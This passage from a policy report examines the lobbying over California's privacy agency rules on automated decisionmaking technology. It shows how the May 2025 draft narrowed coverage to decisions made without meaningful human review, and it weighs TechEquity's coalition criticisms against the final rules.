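Mactaggart's dissent was valuable to business groups because he had written Proposition 24. Their filings repeatedly quote him from the transcript. He said the definition covered the way people had used computers "for 30 or 40 years", and that the agency could never review the tens of thousands of risk assessments it would receive. He also said that no opt-out should be required "if a human is materially involved in a decision", and that the measure had never been intended to stop first-party advertising.

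His views do not establish what the voters approved, and he had also worried about rules that were too weak. The ACLU quoted him as warning at a board meeting in March 2024 that "a small loophole ends up being something you can drive a truck through".

Vinhcent Le lost his seat on the California Privacy Protection Agency board in January 2025. He had worked on algorithmic bias at the Greenlining Institute, a racial-justice group, and a previous Assembly speaker had appointed him in 2021, according to CalChamber Alert's *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2021). He was still listed as a member at the January 27 meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency (2025)). Robert Rivas, the speaker by then, had the legal power to replace him. TechEquity's side called Le a champion of consumers and workers, but no public explanation connects his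 removal to the ADMT rules.

Eighteen legislators wrote to the board on the Legislature's letterhead on February 19. In *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (Members of the California Legislature, 2025), they argued that the agency had no authority to regulate AI, and asked it to scale back the ADMT rules and redraft the whole package to reduce its cost. They cited the $3.5 billion figure and the 98,000 initial job losses, but left out the agency's projection of 241,000 additional jobs by 2036, which depended partly on the inflated cybercrime savings.

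Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, later confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The Chamber declined to say whether it was involved. The Chamber also ran a public campaign asking people to speak at the board's April 4 meeting and to write to the board, legislators and the governor (CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*). At that meeting, Mactaggart worried that industry lawsuits could overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork.

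Newsom wrote to the board on April 23, according to *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules* by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. He warned of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs", and urged the agency to carry out Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". LAist reported that he also supported a proposal to roll back the rules. Fisher Phillips wrote that he was concerned the rules could stifle innovation and drive AI companies out of California.

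The governor's letter was unusual, but he wrote that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff "over the last year", as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. His power to appoint board members gave his opinion more weight than an ordinary comment. Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, told KQED it was unfortunate to see industry talking points in a letter from the governor. On May 1, the board discussed a weaker draft, which EPIC (2025) blamed on "immense pressure" from the tech industry, some lawmakers and Newsom.

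### Was it an "anti-democratic assault"?

On April 15, eight days before Newsom wrote, TechEquity signed an open letter about this pressure. The 28 signers included the state labor federation, SEIU California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They cited the business testimony, the legislators' letter and Le's removal, described "an anti-democratic assault on a state agency and its staff", and asked the board to finish the rules as the voters had directed (TechEquity (2025)).

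The charge is stronger than the documented evidence supports. Lobbying an agency and commenting on its drafts are lawful, and TechEquity's coalition was doing both. Voters had also elected Newsom and the legislators. Proposition 24 required the agency to write ADMT rules but left their scope open, so asking for narrower rules did not amount to asking the agency to defy the voters. The open letter also overstated the legislators' demand by describing it as a call to start from scratch, when they had asked for ADMT rules focused on the statute's specific instruction.

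The coalition had a better case for a narrower complaint, that readers of the February 19 letter would have taken it as the legislators' own assessment without knowing that the leading business opponent of the rules had drafted it. Those 18 legislators were a small part of the 120-member Legislature. Le's removal is harder to judge. It was lawful, and although it came while the board was considering the rules, the timing alone does not show why he lost his seat.

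## What do the final rules require, and how do they compare with what TechEquity wanted?

The final rules apply only when a business lets software make an important decision about someone without real human review. The person gets advance notice, a right to ask how the software worked and, with large exceptions, a right to opt out. TechEquity's coalition had wanted people to have these rights even when somebody properly reviews the software's output before deciding.

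Almost all of the narrowing came in the May 2025 draft. The agency made no substantive changes after the public commented on that draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Any accurate criticisms the coalition made of the May draft therefore also apply to the final rules.

### What the May 2025 draft cut

The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), the November 2024 draft, counted software as ADMT if its output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. The draft gave the example of a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The May draft replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", and defined the new phrase as using the software's output to decide without human involvement.

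The agency also shortened the list of significant decisions. It removed insurance, criminal justice (such as posting bail bonds) and essential goods like groceries and medicine. Assigning work stayed on the list for employees but not for independent contractors. The ADMT duties no longer applied to profiling people at work, in public places or for advertising, or to using their data to train software. The agency also deleted a section that would have made businesses check that tools such as emotion recognition worked as intended and did not discriminate.

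TechEquity Action signed a letter of protest on June 2 with 40 other organizations and 11 individuals, most of them academics. In the letter, published by EPIC (2025), they wrote that the agency had adopted none of their January recommendations and that each draft had conceded more to business. They also cited an estimate staff had given the board on May 1 that, with the narrower definitions, only 10% of the firms covered by the CCPA would fall under the ADMT rules. If staff meant 10% of the 52,326 businesses in the agency's earlier cost estimate, that would be about 5,200.

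The signers concluded that the rules would protect even fewer than 10% of these firms' workers, because not everyone at a firm is subject to its software. That doesn't follow. The firms that fully automate decisions may well be the largest, so a tenth of the firms could employ far more than a tenth of the workers.

### The final text

The test of human involvement is in the definitions of the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). A business avoids the ADMT rules only if the person reviewing the output meets all three conditions:

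- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyzes the output along with any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

In its replies to comments in *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency wrote that analyzing the output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, and that the reviewer does not have to look at "all" information.

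The remaining significant decisions concern financial services, housing, education, work and health care. Decisions about work include hiring, promotion, pay, demotion, suspension and firing. The rules explicitly exclude advertising.

A business must give the pre-use notice when or before it collects the data it plans to process. The notice must name the specific decision, explain how the software uses personal information and describe what happens to people who opt out. But the business may include this in the general notice it already gives when it collects data, where people could easily miss it.

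If someone opts out in advance, the business must make the decision without the software. If they opt out later, the business has 15 business days to stop using it on their data. A business can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human. Employers have two further exceptions, one for hiring and one for assigning work or setting pay, which apply if the software works for the employer's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Schools have a similar exception for admissions.

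In one change, the agency went further than the coalition had asked, deleting the opt-out exception for security, fraud prevention and safety instead of tightening it. Businesses may still leave information out of their notices and explanations if disclosing it would compromise security or reveal trade secrets.

The risk assessment requirement applies to more activities than the ADMT duties do. A business must do an assessment if it sells personal information, processes sensitive data such as Social Security numbers, or uses ADMT for a significant decision. It must also do one if it systematically observes workers or job applicants and uses software to infer things like their performance or reliability, or if it infers things about people from their presence in a sensitive location, such as a union office. A business must assess a new activity before starting it. For activities that began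 before 2026 and continue, it has until December 31, 2027. Businesses must send the agency their first summary information by April 1, 2028.

The table compares the main requests with the two texts.

| Issue | Coalition's request | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that helps a person decide | Cover it if it "assists" the decision and materially affects people | Covered if its output is a key factor | Not covered if a person properly reviews the output |
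| Notice after an adverse decision | Keep it, and add discipline and changes to shifts | Required within 15 business days | Not required |
| The output itself, such as a score | Disclose on request | Disclose on request | The explanation "may include" it |
| How other people scored | Disclose | Optional | Optional |
| Refusing opt-outs in hiring, pay and work assignment | Not allowed under a special exception | Allowed if the business has evaluated the software and added safeguards | Allowed if the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate |
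| Human appeal | Trained, independent reviewer; answer within 14 days | Reviewer who understands the decision and can overturn it | Reviewer who can interpret the output, weighs other information and can overturn the decision |
| Consulting workers on risk assessments | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits | Prohibited, with power for the agency to step in | Prohibited | Restricting or prohibiting them is the "goal" |

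### How accurate was the June letter?

The coalition was right that businesses no longer have to disclose the output, which the November draft required them to provide on request. Under the final rules, a business must explain the software's logic well enough for a person to understand how it processed her information to produce an output about her. The explanation may include the output but doesn't have to. The coalition called the access right "a hollow promise" without a requirement to disclose the output. That goes too far, because the business must still tell her the outcome and how it used the output to reach it, and it would be awkward to explain how software arrived at a score without revealing the score. Still, a business could say that her credit history counted against her and leave out the number.

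The signers were also right about the ban on uses whose risks outweigh their benefits. The agency retitled that section "Goal of a Risk Assessment" and replaced the ban with the statute's wording about goals. A business must still determine whether the risks outweigh the benefits and record whether it will go ahead. If a business found that they did and went ahead, the agency could argue that the business had defeated the purpose of the law, but nothing in that section would forbid the decision.

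A less visible change, which the letter does not mention, makes this worse. The agency can require a business to submit its risk assessment report within 30 days. But under the agency's definition, the report can leave out the benefits and the negative impacts on privacy, even though the business has to identify both in its assessment. The agency could therefore receive a complete report and be unable to tell how the business weighed one against the other. Under the November draft, businesses would also have sent the agency a short version of every assessment. Now they send mainly counts of the assessments, the categories of data involved and an executive's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the assessments took place.

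The coalition's broadest claim was that "even a modicum of human involvement" would exempt software from the rules. The three conditions require more than that, at least as written, and a manager who approves whatever the software recommends does not meet them.

The agency answered a similar objection by writing that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because doing so would violate the CCPA. That is legally correct, but the coalition worried that nobody would find out if a business did so. Employers in New York City also had a legal duty, and CDT noted that outsiders could not readily tell which of them were complying.

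The ADMT rules still cover workers in some ways, contrary to the claim that the changes "effectively dropped" them. The transcription worker in Samantha Gordon's testimony lost an hour's pay when software rejected a batch of files. If she is a contractor, the rules no longer cover how a platform assigns her work, but they do cover "per-assignment compensation". She could therefore ask for an explanation if nobody reviewed the rejection and it counts as a decision about her pay. The rules probably also still cover the letter's example of "robo-firings" by gig platforms, since the limit to employees applies only to the assignment of work.

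The coalition had a stronger case on the opt-out. An employer that wants to refuse opt-outs no longer has to evaluate its software first. The new condition is tougher as written, because the software must actually work and not discriminate, while the old condition required only an evaluation and safeguards. But an employer that never checks may sincerely believe it qualifies, and a worker would have trouble proving that it doesn't. The coalition had dismissed the evaluation requirement in January as adding no protection, but by June it counted the requirement among the "few barriers" that the agency had removed.

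### The Fresno renter under both versions

Suppose the renter's property company is large enough for the CCPA to apply, and its software rejects everyone below a certain score without anyone looking at the results. Both versions treat this as using ADMT to make a significant decision. Under both, the company must notify her before it runs the software, and must either let her opt out or let her appeal to a person.

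The differences come after the rejection. Under the November draft, the company would have had 15 business days to tell her that it had used ADMT and that she could ask about it. If she asked, she would have gotten the score and the main factors behind it. Under the final rules, she has to remember the earlier notice and ask unprompted, and the company may be able to explain its decision without giving her the score. She is better off in one respect, because the company can no longer refuse an opt-out by citing fraud prevention.

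Now suppose a manager reviews each score. She understands what it measures, reads each applicant's references and pay stubs, and sometimes accepts people with low scores. She rejects the renter mainly because of the score. Under the November draft, the score was a key factor, so the renter would have had the same rights. Under the final rules, the renter has none of them, and nobody has to tell her there was a score. The company may still need a risk assessment if it processes her Social Security number, but it does not have to show her the assessment.

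The manager in the original example only glanced at the score and did not analyze it or weigh it against anything else, so the final rules should cover her company. They should also cover many of the landlords in TechEquity's survey who said they simply follow the screening tool's recommendation, provided that their businesses are big enough, which many probably are not. The agency left out landlords who consider the score alongside other information.

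The CCPA exempts certain data, including much of what federal credit-reporting law already regulates. A tenant-screening score based on a consumer report may therefore fall outside both versions of the rules, whoever reviews it. The November draft mentioned these exemptions in its definition of a significant decision, but the agency later removed the reference because the exemptions apply by statute anyway.

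### The vote and the agency's reasons

The board adopted the rules 5–0 on July 24, 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Alastair Mactaggart, who had voted against opening formal rulemaking in November, therefore voted for them.

In its statement of reasons, the agency said it narrowed the definition of ADMT mainly to focus on "a higher-risk use", meaning decisions without human involvement, and to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement. It also wanted to bring the rules closer to laws elsewhere. It added "at this time" to many of these explanations and wrote that it might later revisit the definitions of ADMT and significant decisions.

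The simplicity argument is reasonable, and it explains most of the cuts. But the agency didn't support its claim about risk well enough when it explained the definition. The Greenlining Institute's *Greenlining Comment to the CPPA Re Rulemaking* (2025) called the new wording "a clear attempt to exempt major ADMT use cases". The institute also objected to the implication that minimal human involvement makes a system safe. Other commenters raised automation bias and asked the agency to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources. The agency replied that its definition already requires this and that other laws prohibit discrimination. It did not say why it expected reviewers to resist the bias.

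Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency to restore the reminder of the right of access after adverse decisions and to remove the protection for trade secrets, but the agency did neither.

The agency also rejected requests from businesses. One commenter wanted the rules to cover only fully automated systems. The agency replied that Proposition 24 is not limited to "solely" automated decisions, though it had adopted a definition close to what the commenter wanted. It also refused to exempt recruiters' search software, saying the rules should apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

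Some companies and trade groups thanked the agency for a more workable definition, while others complained that it still covered decades-old business tools. The California Chamber of Commerce said the rules were still harmful. ESA, a video game trade group, objected in comments published by the CPPA that the agency had given businesses more time for cybersecurity audits without changing which businesses had to do them.

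The law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the exception for human involvement makes California's rules narrower than Colorado's. Colorado's test is whether the software "materially influences" a decision, which would probably include a score that a careful manager relied on. For automated decisions, this casts doubt on the agency's claim that Californians would continue to have "the strongest privacy protections in the country". The agency made that claim in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), when the Office of Administrative Law approved the package in September.

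### Where things stand in December 2026

The ADMT duties begin on January 1, 2027, and a business that already uses ADMT for significant decisions must comply by that date. There is therefore no record yet of how businesses will apply the human involvement test. The risk assessment rules have been in force since the start of 2026, but the agency will not receive the first routine submissions until 2028.

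The agency has returned to some of the same subjects. It is auditing gig platforms and has considered new rules on employee data. Its board also received staff recommendations on notices and disclosures in November, according to the agency's *Meeting Materials November 5-6, 2026* (2026). That work is still preliminary. No contribution by TechEquity to these efforts is known.
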